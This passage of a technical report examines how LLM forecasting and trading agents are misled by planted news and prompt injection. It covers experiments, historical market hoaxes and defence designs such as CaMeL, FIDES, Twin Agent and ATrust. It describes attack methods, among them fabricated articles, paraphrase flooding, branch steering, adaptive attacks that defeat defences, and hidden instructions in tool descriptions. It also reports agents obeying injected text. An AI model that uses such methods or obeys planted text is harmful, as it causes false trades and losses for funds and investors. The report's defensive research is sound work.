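In the second experiment, Zhang and Stadie put the article in an archive of genuine news and left each system to find it. A system that ran a single search found it in 17% of runs. They also rebuilt two leading forecasting systems from their published descriptions. The AIA Forecaster, from the investment firm Bridgewater, has ten agents and a supervisor, and xAI's Grok system averages eight separate runs. The rebuilt versions found the article in 88% and 90% of runs, respectively, because their agents search many times with different queries. In one run, the Grok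 system changed its five-day forecast for Disney's shares from a 1.4% rise to a 2.4% fall after it found an invented report of a $2.5 billion fine.

Averaging over many agents gave some protection. On stock questions, the article reversed 33% of the AIA Forecaster's forecasts that had opposed it and 41% of the Grok system's, though some of those reversals were random. On political questions, the rates were 63% and 74%.

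A large archive evidently gives little protection against a false article written to suit the question. Lu and Zhang used an archive of 17.4 million articles, and their search returned 84% of the planted ones. The other archives held only about 3,000 to 4,500 passages, so tests on them alone leave open whether false articles would be harder to find on the open web.

In 29% of attacked runs, the AIA Forecaster's supervisor wrote that the event rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage. But the supervisor can replace the agents' average only when it is highly confident, and it did so in just 10 of 300 runs. A fund could act on these warnings more reliably by having ordinary software hold any order that rests on a single report.

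Contradictory stories didn't make the models cautious either. Zhang and Stadie gave one system two invented reports about Texas Instruments, one about a large supply contract and the other about an antitrust lawsuit. It forecast a rise of 4.0% when the contract came first and a fall of 6.5% when the lawsuit came first. In tests of this kind, the models mentioned the conflict in 83% of their written explanations but didn't hedge on the direction in any of the 614.

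The damage would be hard to see in a track record. On the stock questions, 48% of forecasts got the direction right without the attack and 52% with it. Accuracy fell from 50% to 15% when the false article pointed the wrong way and rose from 46% to 86% when it pointed the right way. The false articles pointed the right way about half the time, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

### Filtering passages and splitting the archive

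Zhang and Stadie then tested two defences. One was passage filtering, in which the forecasting model first classifies each retrieved passage separately and the software removes any classified as fabricated. On the stock questions, this cut reversals from 74% to 23%, close to the level of random variation. It removed nearly every invented article, but also 47% of a separate set of fresh genuine articles. It did not stop the altered genuine articles, which reversed 32% of opposing forecasts with or without the filter. An attacker facing the filter therefore has to use this weaker kind of article.

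Partitioned retrieval, which draws on RobustRAG, splits the archive into separate parts, has the model make one forecast from each, and reports the median, the middle value when the forecasts are in order. This method doesn't involve judging the text. Suppose the fund splits its material on Alder into seven parts, and the seven runs value the shares at $48, $49, $50, $51, $52, $53 and $54. The median is the fourth value, $51.

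If a false report reaches three parts and the runs on those parts return $20, the median, which is the fourth-lowest value, is the lowest of the four unaffected values. It falls to $48 if the attacker happened to reach the three highest runs. With four corrupted parts, the median is $20, so the attacker controls the result.

Three corrupted parts therefore can't push the median outside the range of the unaffected values. They can still do some harm, since a move from $51 to $48 could turn "hold" into "sell" when the shares trade at $50. Zhang and Stadie used eight parts. With an even number, the median is the average of the middle two values, so four corrupted parts can again move it any distance, and the eighth part adds no protection against this.

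When the false article was in only one part, it reversed 14% of opposing forecasts, compared with 82% when all eight runs read it. An attacker can counter this by publishing more articles. Four articles that told the same invented story from different angles, such as an earnings report and a story about the wider economy, reversed 38%. Lu and Zhang found a similar weakness in small models that made one forecast per document. One false article had no clear effect, but five reversed 52% of opposing forecasts.

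Partitioning depends on the number of reports, so it treats a true exclusive report just like a false one. If one outlet breaks the news of a real Alder recall, only one run reads the article, and the median may hardly move. In the experiments, partitioning weakened the response to a genuine new article by about a third. Partitioning is also difficult for companies with little coverage. If the store has three articles about Alder, at least four of the seven parts have none.

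Lastly, Zhang and Stadie combined the defences by running the filter inside each part. The table shows the percentage of opposing forecasts that reversed. When they reran the undefended system without an attack, 9% of these forecasts reversed.

| False articles in the archive | Partitioning alone | Partitioning and filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 invented | 15.4 | 10.6 |
| 4 invented, from different angles | 38.5 | 10.6 |
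| 4 altered genuine articles | 16.7 | 7.1 |
| 8 altered genuine articles | 18.5 | 14.3 |
| 16 altered genuine articles | 25.9 | 17.9 |

The altered articles in each of the last three rows are one article and its paraphrases. Sixteen of them defeated the combination under a rule that Zhang and Stadie set in advance. But the test used only 42 questions, and a rate of 17.9% is not statistically distinguishable from the 9% in a rerun. The protection seems to weaken gradually as the number of copies grows. Nobody has tested more than sixteen, and an attacker can make more with little effort.

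Even with no attack, the combined defence changed 29% of decisions, compared with 9% for a simple rerun, and discarded 39% of the genuine news it retrieved. The share of forecasts too small to act on rose from 62% to 76%. Each forecast took 48 model calls. Zhang and Stadie report no measurable loss of accuracy, but their tests could not have detected a loss of a few percentage points.

A fund can split its own knowledge store in this way but not the open web, so an agent that searches the web could use only the filter.

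### Real channels, false reports

The fund can check who published a story and whether anyone else can confirm it, rather than study the wording. Models don't reliably do this unprompted, and the claimed publisher did not affect Lu and Zhang's forecasters. A filter that admitted only the 2,000 most frequent publishers stopped articles from unknown sites, but when Lu and Zhang relabeled the articles with the names of admitted publishers, they reversed 77% of opposing forecasts. The publisher's name is therefore useful only if it comes from a source that the attacker can't edit, such as the fund's own provenance records.

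A report may be false even when its source is correctly named. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported two explosions at the White House and an injured president. The Syrian Electronic Army, which supported President Bashar al-Assad, claimed responsibility, according to DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* (2013). The S&P 500 briefly lost $136.5 billion in value in three minutes, according to Reuters data cited in Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message*.

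The message would have passed a check that it came from AP's account. Comparing it with AP's news wire would have raised doubts, because it never appeared there. Many reporters work at the White House, so the lack of separate reports from other news organisations was also evidence that no explosions had happened. For Alder, a lack of other reports would be much weaker evidence, since hours might pass before a second reporter looked into a recall.

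The fake Walmart release about Litecoin on 13 September 2021 went out over GlobeNewswire, a genuine press release service, which blamed a "fraudulent user account" (Fox Business, *GlobeNewswire blames Walmart-Litecoin fakery on 'fraudulent user account'*, 2021). Litecoin jumped from about $175 to $233, and Reuters, CNBC and Yahoo Finance reported the release's claim (AP, *FACT FOCUS*, 2021). Walmart (2021) then stated that it had no relationship with Litecoin.

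Litecoin's verified Twitter account had also repeated the news. According to the later version of AP's *Fact focus*, an employee had seen the release on GlobeNewswire and believed it. A rule that counted two authenticated channels as independent sources would have treated the tweet as confirmation from the other party to the deal and accepted the story. The better clues were that Walmart's website didn't mention the deal and that the contact e-mail in the release didn't match the company's web address.

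On 7 April 2025, a false headline about tariffs spread, and no one has identified a hack or fraudulent account behind it. At about 8:30 a.m., a Fox News presenter asked Kevin Hassett, the White House's chief economic adviser, whether President Trump would consider a 90-day pause in tariffs. Hassett replied only that the president would decide. Less than two hours later, the headline claimed that Hassett had said Trump was considering one. The table draws on CNN's *How Actual ‘Fake News’ on X Caused Real Market Whiplash Monday Morning* (2025) and Czopek's *Trump official didn’t confirm a tariff pause, but markets rallied* (2025).

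| Time | Who repeated the claim | What they relied on |
|---|---|---|
| 10:11 | Hammer Capital, a small X account | A headline that trading desks were passing round, by its own account |
| 10:13 | Walter Bloomberg, an X account with about 850,000 followers | Another X post, and the rise in share prices |
| 10:15 | CNBC | A headline whose source its presenters were still looking for |
| 10:19 | Reuters | CNBC |

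By 10:19, a program that counted outlets would have found four reporting the claim, including one of the world's largest news agencies. None of them had confirmed it with Hassett or the White House. CNBC reported the White House's denial at 10:33. The false headline caused a $2.4 trillion swing in the stock market, according to Fox Business' *CNBC issues on-air correction after pushing viral falsehood about Trump tariff 'pause'*.

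Prices had begun to rise at 10:09, and the people behind the Walter Bloomberg account took the rise as a sign that the headline was credible. Their post then reached hundreds of thousands of followers while the market was still rising. An agent that checks a recall story against a fall in Alder's price can make the same mistake, because the story may have caused the fall.

On 9 April, Trump did announce a 90-day pause in some tariffs for every country except China. But the 7 April headline was false, because Hassett hadn't said what it claimed. A fund that tests its checks on old news should therefore judge each story by what was true when it appeared.

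### What signatures and official filings prove

Digital signatures would have helped in some of these cases. If Walmart had signed its press releases with its own key and readers had checked the signatures, they would have caught the fake one, because whoever wrote it had only a GlobeNewswire account. In the AP case, the result would have depended on where AP kept the key. If its Twitter account had signed every post automatically, the hackers' post would have had a valid signature. A signature wouldn't have stopped the tariff headline, because CNBC made the mistake itself and could have signed it.

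A signature proves only who made a claim, and how much that limit matters depends on the claim. If Alder signs a notice that it is recalling a soup, the notice is more or less the recall, so proof of origin is nearly proof of truth. But if Alder signs a statement that it earned $2.90 a share, the signature proves only that Alder said so. Wang and Saxena note that nobody has yet built the infrastructure for companies to sign their claims in a form that trading agents can check.

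Official filings can also be false. On 14 May 2015, a firm calling itself PTG Capital used EDGAR, the SEC's public filing system, to announce an offer for the cosmetics company Avon at $18.75 a share. Avon's shares had been trading at around $6.50, and the filing sent them up 20%, according to the SEC (2015). PTG did not exist, and the SEC later dropped it from its lawsuit as a fictitious entity.

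Primack (2015), in *SEC enables Avon stock scam, and doesn't seem to care*, explains that a fake takeover offer appeared under Avon's ticker although Avon hadn't filed it. Outsiders must be able to file documents about a company, for example when they make a real takeover offer. An SEC spokesman told Primack that the agency's filing system is "a repository for what is filed, not what is accurate". A fund's software should therefore store the filer's name separately from the name of the company the filing concerns.

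EDGAR has since become harder to misuse. In September 2025, the SEC began requiring each person who files to log in with individual credentials and multifactor authentication, which gives better evidence of who filed a document (SEC, *Keep Filing—Enroll in EDGAR Next Now*, 2025). SEC staff also review companies' filings, but the SEC says this doesn't guarantee that they are complete and accurate. Alder's filings are good evidence of what Alder is prepared to say under threat of legal penalties. That makes them more reliable than an unsigned article, but it doesn't prove that they are true.

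### What makes two sources independent

Two sources are independent if, when a claim is false, a mistake by one doesn't make the same mistake by the other more likely. Their evidence then multiplies:

odds after = odds before × L₁ × L₂

Each L is how many times more likely a source is to report a recall when there is one than when there isn't. Suppose a rumoured Alder recall has a 20% chance of being real, or odds of 1 to 4, and L is 10 for each of two news outlets. One report raises the odds to 10 to 4, or 71%. A second, independent report raises them to 100 to 4, or 96%. If the second outlet copied the first, it would have published the story whether or not it was true, so its L is 1 and the chance stays at 71%, however many other outlets copy the story.

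An attacker can also make the first report weaker evidence. If anybody with a stolen password can publish through a press release service, a release announcing a recall may be almost as likely to appear when there is no recall as when there is one. The system should count how many separate sources the attacker would have to deceive or take over.

Whether two reports are independent depends on how each source learned of the event. A reporter who phoned Alder and another who phoned a supermarket chain have different sources, but two reporters who read the same press release share one, even if they work for rival outlets. Software can do part of this tracing by following phrases such as "according to CNBC" back to the earliest source and counting stories with nearly identical wording as one. During the tariff episode, several X accounts posted identical messages, according to AP's *Bogus report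 on tariff pause briefly lifted markets* (2025). But software will miss a story that somebody rewrote without naming the source, so a report of unknown origin shouldn't count as a second source.

Wang and Saxena, Lu and Zhang, and Zhang and Stadie all recommend corroboration between independent sources, but none tested it. Zhang and Stadie note that nobody has measured how much genuine news a corroboration rule would discard. The loss could be large for Alder, since a small company's news often comes from one reporter or from the company itself.

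Corroboration also takes time. AP corrected the 2013 report within minutes, the White House denied the tariff headline in about 20, and Walmart denied the Litecoin deal within an hour. An agent that had waited an hour would have avoided all three mistakes, but waiting costs money when the news is true. Suppose the fund can sell 10,000 Alder shares at $47 now or, if the recall is real, at $44 in an hour. Waiting then costs $30,000, the same amount the fund lost in the earlier example by selling on a false recall story.

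If the costs are equal, the fund should wait whenever the report is more likely to be false than true. It should wait on a rumour with a 20% chance of being true, but not on a report with a 71% chance unless it suspects that somebody planted the story. Calling Alder could settle the matter in much less than an hour. The caller should take the number from the fund's own records, because a false report may contain false contact details, as the Avon filing did with its phone numbers.

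## Separating the planner from what it reads

A fund can call Alder Foods to confirm whether the company is recalling a soup, but by then the planner may already have read the recall story and followed an instruction hidden in it. The fund can prevent this by building its agent so that the planner, the model that chooses the steps, never reads the story.

### Fixing the plan before reading

In the plan-then-execute pattern, the planner writes down its steps after it receives the manager's request and before it retrieves anything. According to *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), the plan can be in the product's own format or in ordinary program code. If the manager asks for an e-mailed summary of this week's Alder news, the plan is to fetch the news, summarise it and send the summary to the manager. A story fetched in the first step can't add a fourth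 step or change the recipient, but it can still distort the summary.

The model that writes that summary might obey a hidden instruction if it can call tools, so software can take the tools away first. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, calls this a fence and shows that its timing matters. Suppose the agent reads an outsider's e-mail, then the fund's secret trading plan, and only then loses the ability to send messages. Before losing that ability, the agent could follow an instruction in the e-mail to send the plan out. The software therefore has to remove the ability no later than when the agent reads the first outside text.

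Dongol used a computer proof checker to prove that such a fence protects every plan if it removes every tool a hidden instruction could call and never restores one. Hidden instructions then can't expose any secret that the plan would have kept safe without them. The proof assumes that each hidden instruction is a single tool call and that the secrets don't affect when the model obeys. It covers leaks but not unwanted trades, and an agent that can do nothing would also pass. The Alder agent would lose its order tool when it opened its first news story, as it would under Biba's low-water-mark policy.

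### A model that reads but cannot act

In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed the dual-model pattern as a defence against prompt injection. A privileged model plans and calls the tools but never reads outside text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. The software stores the quarantined model's answers in variables, which the privileged model can pass to tools without reading their contents. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) points out that this restriction blocks injections but limits which tasks the agent can do.

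The pattern suits the news summary, because the privileged model can send the manager a variable called "summary" without reading its contents, but it doesn't suit deciding whether to sell, which depends on those contents. Later designs differ mainly in how much information about the contents reaches the privileged model.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), combines the two patterns. The privileged model turns the request into a program. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and tags every value with its sources. A policy can then block a tool call based on the tags on its inputs. The program can branch on a value, but the privileged model can't revise the plan in response to what the agent finds.

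In Dongol's example, an agent asks the quarantined model to answer an outsider's e-mail and also gives it the user's private notes. An instruction in the e-mail can make the model copy the notes into the reply, which the plan then sends. Tags prevent this because the interpreter marks the reply as private if any of its inputs were private, and the monitor then blocks it. The monitor also blocks a reply that doesn't draw on the notes, because it can't detect whether the model used them. For a fund, the simpler precaution is not to give the quarantined model the analyst's note and a stranger's e-mail together.

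AgentDojo, a common benchmark for such designs, has 97 simulated tasks in office work, travel, banking and messaging. *ATrust* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) tested CaMeL on it with five models, and attacks succeeded at most 0.5% of the time. Without attacks, CaMeL completed 32% to 52% of the tasks, while undefended agents completed 67% to 90%. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate test on Gemini 2.5 Flash, in which CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 41.5% to zero and task completion from 61.9% to 30.9%. This test allowed CaMeL fewer retries than its designers had, which explains a few points of the loss, since the original paper reported about 35% completion.

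### FIDES

FIDES comes from Microsoft researchers, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. Its planner works step by step, like an ordinary agent, and the software hides only the data that would lower the planner's integrity level:

1. Each tool returns its data with labels, which can differ from field to field. The sender of an e-mail might be trusted and the body untrusted.
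2. If a field is less trusted than the planner's context, the software puts it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
3. The planner can pass the variable to a tool, ask a quarantined model about it, or open it. Opening it lowers the level of the planner's context, and so of every later decision.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels on the call and its inputs against a policy.

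For a consequential action such as a payment, the basic policy requires trusted data throughout. In terms of Biba's levels, the call goes ahead only if

min(il(decision to call), il(input 1), …, il(input n)) ≥ the level the tool requires

FIDES also records the type of each answer. The planner can require the quarantined model to answer yes or no or choose from a fixed list, and the software enforces this as the model writes. A yes or no carries one bit of information, too little to contain a hidden instruction. A policy may therefore let the planner act on such an answer even though it came from untrusted text. Costa and colleagues call this a form of endorsement.

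Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Against an ordinary agent, 152 attacks succeeded. Against FIDES with its policy checks off, 21 succeeded, because the planner sometimes opened a variable and followed instructions in it. With the checks on, none succeeded by the researchers' count, though AgentDojo's scoring counted three. The researchers inspected such cases by hand and discounted those in which the policy had blocked the action, the policy allowed it, or the attack had only altered text without changing what the agent did. Discounting altered text is reasonable in a study of hijacked agents, but altered text alone can cost a fund money.

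The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody attacked.

| Tasks | No defence | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Messaging | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Performance fell sharply on banking tasks because 44% of them require the agent to read something before it can know what to do, compared with 5% of office tasks. Many of the failures were by design, such as refusing to schedule a payment that a file told the agent to make. With OpenAI's o1, a better model, the average lead over the ordinary agent with checks doubled from about 8 points to 16. These models are now old, so current ones would probably lose less.

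Hiding data from an agent can also lead it to act on too little evidence. In one banking task, the agent was asked to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The transaction descriptions were in variables that the agent didn't open. It decided a large payment looked suspicious and changed the password, which the benchmark counted as a success. An Alder agent that can't see the news might similarly sell because the price fell.

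### The Alder request, step by step

To use such a design, the manager has to turn the question of whether to cut the Alder holding into a rule, for example: "If Alder has announced a recall today, sell 10,000 shares. Either way, tell me what is new." The privileged model can write the whole plan from that sentence:

```
for story in get_news("Alder Foods", days=1):
    event = ask_quarantined_model(story, allowed_fields)
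    if event.type == "recall" and looks_current(event):
        propose_sale("Alder Foods", 10000)
        break
report_to_manager()
```

The quarantined model processes each story in a fresh context, so an anonymous comment can't lower the level of a vendor's report. It may return only four fields. The levels below are for a story from the vendor, whose news has level 1.

| Field | Permitted values | Integrity level |
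|---|---|---|
| Event type | Recall, results, takeover, change of management, other | 1 |
| Date | A calendar date | 1 |
| Price | The share price given in the story, or blank | 1 |
| Source identifier | The random code of the record | 1 as returned, 3 once the software has matched it to its own table |

The function `looks_current` is ordinary code. It checks that a story has today's date and that any share price the story gives is within 20% of the vendor's live price. The price test would have caught the old United Airlines article.

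The fund's order software then applies one more rule. It refuses a sale unless everything the sale depends on has at least level 2, and a news report reaches level 2 only after a person or a second independent source has confirmed it. The company name and the 10,000 shares come from the manager, at level 3, but the program reached the sale only because of what the story said:

il(sale) = min(3, 3, 1, 1, 1) = 1

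The software therefore refuses the sale and asks someone to verify the recall. If they confirm it by phoning Alder, the software writes a new record of that one fact at level 2, and the sale can go ahead.

This calculation has to include the fields in the `if` line. Software that labels only the inputs to the order tool would let the sale through, because the name and quantity are both trusted. Dongol describes the same gap for secrets. A plan sends an outsider 1 or 0 depending on a private value, and either number passes the tag check because neither is secret in itself. CaMeL has a strict mode, meant to close this gap, that also tags whatever a branch depends on.

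If the story contains an instruction to sell all 40,000 shares, the quarantined model may well follow it, but the model has no order tool and no field for a quantity. It can do no worse than return a wrong event, date or price. At most, that error triggers a proposal to sell 10,000 shares, which the level rule stops.

Forging a source also fails, because the software looks up the source in its own table. If the quarantined model accepts a comment disguised as a vendor's report, the software still finds an anonymous comment at level 0 and refuses the sale. Separating the models isn't enough to stop this attack, since Choi and colleagues got forged data past several designs that separate an agent's parts.

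A false but well-formed report is harder to stop. For example, the vendor might carry an invented recall, dated today, under a genuine identifier. Every field is valid and the quarantined model reads the story correctly, so separating the two models does not block it. Only the level rule prevents the sale, and it will allow the sale once somebody confirms the story.

An attacker can also try to stop the fund from selling. Hidden text in one story could make the quarantined model return "other" for a real recall. The Alder plan would then propose no sale, and the order software would have nothing to check. If the shares fell from $50 to $44, the fund would lose $60,000 on the 10,000 shares it meant to sell. A simple word search for "recall", run alongside the model, would catch crude versions of this attack. Costa and colleagues note a similar case, in which an e-mail contains an instruction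 to write an empty summary.

### The guarantee as an argument

The case for separation doesn't depend on how well either model resists manipulation:

1. The privileged model writes the plan from the manager's request and other trusted text only.
2. Ordinary software runs the plan, and nothing else can call a tool.
3. The quarantined model can only return values of fixed types.
4. So outside text can change values, and through them the branch the program takes, but it can't add a step.
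5. So outside text can't make the agent do anything that the plan doesn't already allow.

Let S be the set of action sequences that the plan allows. For the Alder plan, S has two members: report to the manager, or propose a sale of 10,000 shares and then report. Outside text can determine which sequence in S is carried out but can't add a sequence, so the guarantee is only as good as the worst sequence in S. If the plan let the quarantined model supply the number of shares, S would have 40,001 members, including a sale of the whole holding, and an attacker could cause that sale without breaking the guarantee.

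The argument is valid, but a fund can easily break its first premise. CaMeL and FIDES assume that tools are trustworthy. If a vendor's tool descriptions contain a hidden instruction, it reaches the privileged model before the model writes the plan. For this reason, Dongol's model treats descriptions from an untrusted server as outside text. The fund can write its own descriptions of the tools it uses and have the software ignore the vendor's. The premise also fails if the manager pastes a stranger's text into the request, or if the planner starts by loading notes that an earlier run saved from the web.

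A plan can also be wrong without any attack. "Sell if there is a recall" triggers the same sale whether the recall covers one batch of a minor soup or Alder's whole range.

### A false fact can pick the wrong branch

The main objection is that a financial decision is supposed to depend on outside facts. Costa and colleagues have a definition that makes this precise. Let T(d) be the set of action sequences that would complete a task correctly when the outside data are d. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence is correct whatever the data, that is, if

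T(d₁) ∩ T(d₂) ∩ … ≠ ∅

Sending the manager a summary passes this test because the same three steps are right whatever the news. The Alder rule fails because the right sequence includes a sale only if there is a recall, so no sequence is right in both cases. To follow the rule correctly, an agent must base its decision to sell on at least one bit of outside information, and anyone who can falsify that bit can make the agent decide wrongly.

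*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts the dual-model design to agents that operate a computer, calls this weakness branch steering. In its examples, a fake button fools the model that looks at the screen, and the agent takes a dangerous path that was already in its plan. The paper adds redundant checks of what is on the screen. Redundancy makes sense when a model misperceives something, but it doesn't help when the text itself is false, because two models that correctly read the same invented recall will both report it.

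A later system called COBRA, from *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), commits in advance to a branching plan and to constraints on each branch. The sale branch for Alder could carry a maximum of 10,000 shares and a minimum price, which would limit the loss if the agent took that branch wrongly. The paper leaves open how to check the meaning of free-form content, so an invented recall could still lead the agent to sell within those limits.

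The objection is right, but separation still reduces the possible loss. At the earlier example's loss of $3 a share, a planner that obeyed a hidden order to sell everything would lose $120,000 on 40,000 shares. The separated agent would lose $30,000 on 10,000 shares, and only if the false story also got past the level rule. With separation, planted text can only mislead the agent about whether the recall happened, rather than make it do anything its tools allow.

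### Endorsement as the reply

Endorsement addresses that question. If a stated check can raise the recall from level 1 to level 2, the agent can act on outside facts without trusting every outside text. But people use the word "endorsement" for checks that establish very different things.

FIDES endorses data by type. A yes-or-no answer is safe in that it can't contain an instruction, but it can still be wrong. Costa and colleagues also mention that a system might upgrade a document after a classifier finds no injection in it, though they warn against relying too much on such detectors. An invented recall contains no injection, so the classifier would pass it and the software would label the false report as trusted. For a sale, the fund needs endorsement based on evidence about the event, such as the independent confirmation described earlier. Even then, if two independent reports make a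 recall 96% likely, about one endorsed recall in 25 is false.

People can also endorse data. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built an agent called Prudentia on top of FIDES. Prudentia tells the planner about the labels and policies in advance, and lets the planner ask the user to endorse a piece of text before opening it. If an e-mail lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the e-mail once instead of approving ten separate actions. With o4-mini on AgentDojo, Prudentia needed about 19 human decisions over all the tasks it completed, compared with 37 for FIDES, and completed 73% of tasks, compared with 76% for FIDES. With o3-mini, it completed 59% of tasks without any human decisions, compared with 50% for FIDES and 24% for an agent that must ask before every consequential action. Kolluri and colleagues did not ask any users to make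 these decisions. They counted the actions that would have needed approval and assumed that people would approve the right ones.

Fewer questions should mean people read them more carefully. But endorsing a whole text is risky for a fund. Suppose the manager phones Alder, learns that the recall is real and endorses the story. If the story ends with a hidden order to sell everything, the manager has endorsed the order too, and the planner now reads it as trusted text. The manager should endorse the typed fact, "Alder recall, today", and leave the story at level 1. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of the endorsement screen to future work.

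### Research that nobody can plan

The recall rule worked because the manager could state it in advance. The steps for answering a question such as "What could hurt Alder next year?" can't be planned in advance, because each one depends on what the agent found in the last. The agent might find a lawsuit in a filing, look up the judge's earlier rulings, and then discover that a supplier faces the same claim.

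Plans that try to cover every possibility grow quickly. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* found that plans for operating a computer needed about ten times as many tool calls and branches as plans for AgentDojo tasks, and that roughly half the steps were fallbacks that went unused in any given run. *AgentDyn* (2026) is a benchmark of 60 tasks that unfold as the agent works. All the defences it tested on GPT-4o lost much of their usefulness on these tasks, and most kept attack success rates low largely by blocking too much. *AutoDojo* (2026) sorts the same tasks by how much the user left unsaid. Only 18 were fully specified, and the other 42 left open either the action or its details, as a request to research Alder would.

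Twin Agent drops the fixed plan and uses two models. The explorer reads everything but can't act. At each step it sends a short hint to the actor, which can use the tools but otherwise sees only trusted text. The explorer can see what the actor has done so far, so the hint needs only the information missing for the next step. Hu and colleagues limited hints to 100 characters in most tests and 200 on AgentDojo, and checked each one with an injection detector. They kept hints short because, they argue, the injections that still work on recent models are usually long.

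On 232 software repair tasks with GPT-5.2, attacks succeeded 97% of the time without a defence and never with Twin Agent. Twin Agent also completed slightly more tasks (62.5% against 61.2%). A strict version of the two-model design, with no hints, completed none because information identifying the bug never reached the actor. On 60 tasks in finance and customer management, Twin Agent cut successful attacks on Gemini 3.5 Flash from 16 to 2.

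Hu and colleagues also used their knowledge of the design to build an attack against it. The attack took over the explorer every time, which they expected, and made it pass on a crafted hint. The actor then carried out the attacker's command in 11 of the 232 tasks (4.7%). It never did so again in five reruns of those 11 tasks, so the failures seem to be partly chance. They state that the design has no formal guarantee. The design also cost about twice as much to run as the undefended agent.

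The length limit does little to stop false news. "Alder is recalling its best-selling soup" is 40 characters long and contains no instruction for a detector to find. The software repair agent could usually test a hint against the program it was repairing, but a trading agent has no comparable way to check whether the recall is real.

ATrust relaxes the boundary in a different way. At first, the trusted material is only the user's request. Each time a tool returns a result, a small model trained for the purpose splits the result into pieces and selects the ones the task needs. Those pieces are added to the trusted material, which the planner uses to make its next decision. The rest never reaches the planner. The table shows Zhang and Lu's results with GPT-4o, in percent. The figures for tasks completed come from runs without attacks.

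| Defence | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo attacks successful | AgentDyn tasks completed | AgentDyn attacks successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9 | 46.7 | 53.3 | 37.8 |
| CaMeL | 33.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ATrust | 79.1 | 1.2 | 63.3 | 4.4 |

CaMeL may have scored zero on AgentDyn partly because it lacked suitable policies, since *AutoDojo* notes that it needs extensive policies written for each group of tasks. But a fund would have to write such policies too, and it couldn't do so for research whose steps it doesn't know in advance.

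ATrust's protection weakens against attackers who know how it works. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate on AgentDyn rose from 3.6% to 12.1% when the attacker added a sentence saying that all the sources were trusted and useful. The rate without ATrust was 50.2%. A more serious problem for a fund is that ATrust admits text because it is relevant. An invented recall is relevant to a question about Alder, so ATrust would add it to the trusted material, which in Biba's terms means endorsing a claim because of its subject.

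A fund can get most of the benefit of both approaches by researching and trading in separate runs. A research agent, perhaps built like Twin Agent or ATrust, reads widely and follows whatever it finds, but has no tool for placing orders. The manager reads its report and writes a narrow rule like the one about the recall. A second agent, with a fixed plan and typed fields, carries out the rule. The second agent should use the original records rather than the report, because a false story that misled the research agent may have misled the manager too.

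## Limits between the agent's decision and the market

An agent with a fixed plan and typed fields can still sell Alder Foods shares because of a recall that never happened. The fund also needs order limits that apply whether or not the agent's belief is true.

An agent can lose money even without a false story or an attacker. In February 2026 Lobstar Wilde, an experimental agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet, tried to send a small gift of tokens to a stranger who had asked for money on X. Instead it sent its whole holding, worth hundreds of thousands of dollars at the quoted price. Its developer reportedly blamed a restart, after which the agent had lost track of what the wallet held. A $500 limit on each transfer would have stopped this if software separate from the agent had calculated the transfer's value from the tokens actually leaving the wallet.

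### What each limit needs to know

The table gives some limits that the fund's order software could apply to Alder.

| Limit | Example | What the software has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Order size | No order above 10,000 shares | The order |
| Daily total | No more than 10,000 shares sold in 24 hours | Recent orders from all the fund's agents |
| Position | The fund keeps at least 20,000 shares unless a person approves | The custodian's count of the shares |
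| Price | No sale below $47.50 | A recent price |
| Restricted list | No trades in listed companies | The share's security code |
| Rate | No more than five orders an hour | The time and a count of orders |
| Delay | A 20-minute wait before any sale based on news | The time, and fresh evidence after the wait |

The simplest limits are the hardest to defeat because they need the least information. A cap on order size, for example, uses only the quantity stated in the order.

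A price limit works best as part of the order itself. A limit order, unlike a market order, states the worst price the fund will accept. If the investors who overpaid for Berkshire Hathaway in June 2024 had set a limit of $200, their orders would have gone unfilled.

A restricted list names the companies a firm may not trade, for example because its staff know about an unannounced takeover. If the agent tries to trade one of these companies, the software should return only a general refusal. If it replies that the company is on the list, the agent may repeat this in a summary that other people read, which can reveal that the firm has confidential information about the company.

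A delay gives other people time to expose a false story. In the United Airlines episode, the company's denial appeared 19 minutes after the shares began to plunge, so an agent that waited 20 minutes could have read it before selling. But the software has to check the evidence again after the wait instead of just releasing the original order.

All these limits also block good trades. If the recall is real and Alder falls from $50 to $44, a cap of 10,000 shares leaves the fund with 30,000 shares that have lost $180,000. The fund can reduce this cost by letting a person authorise a larger sale.

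### How small orders add up

Suppose a retail investor's agent has $20,000 of buying power (its cash plus what it may borrow) and each decision can trade at most 5% of that. One false story can then cause at most $1,000 of trading. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, an agent with the same buying power and no such cap traded about $16,000 after each piece of false good news.

The attacker can publish more stories, though. If the cap stays at $1,000, twenty successful stories use up the whole $20,000. If the cap is 5% of whatever buying power remains, the total after n purchases is

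$20,000 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ)

which is about $8,000 after ten purchases and $12,800 after twenty. Either way, the cap on each decision only slows the attacker down.

A daily cap of $2,000 puts a real limit on the day's trading:

forced trading in a day ≤ min(n × $1,000, $2,000)

The daily cap has to apply to the sum of purchases and sales. If the software subtracts one from the other, an attacker can make the agent repeatedly buy and sell $1,000 of a share without reaching the cap. Fifty rounds come to $100,000 of trading. In a thinly traded share, where each trade might cost 2%, the investor would lose $2,000.

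Even with a daily cap, the agent could buy $10,000 of one stock over five days. A position cap of $3,000 per stock prevents this. If the stock then falls 20%, the investor loses at most $600, however many false stories the agent acted on.

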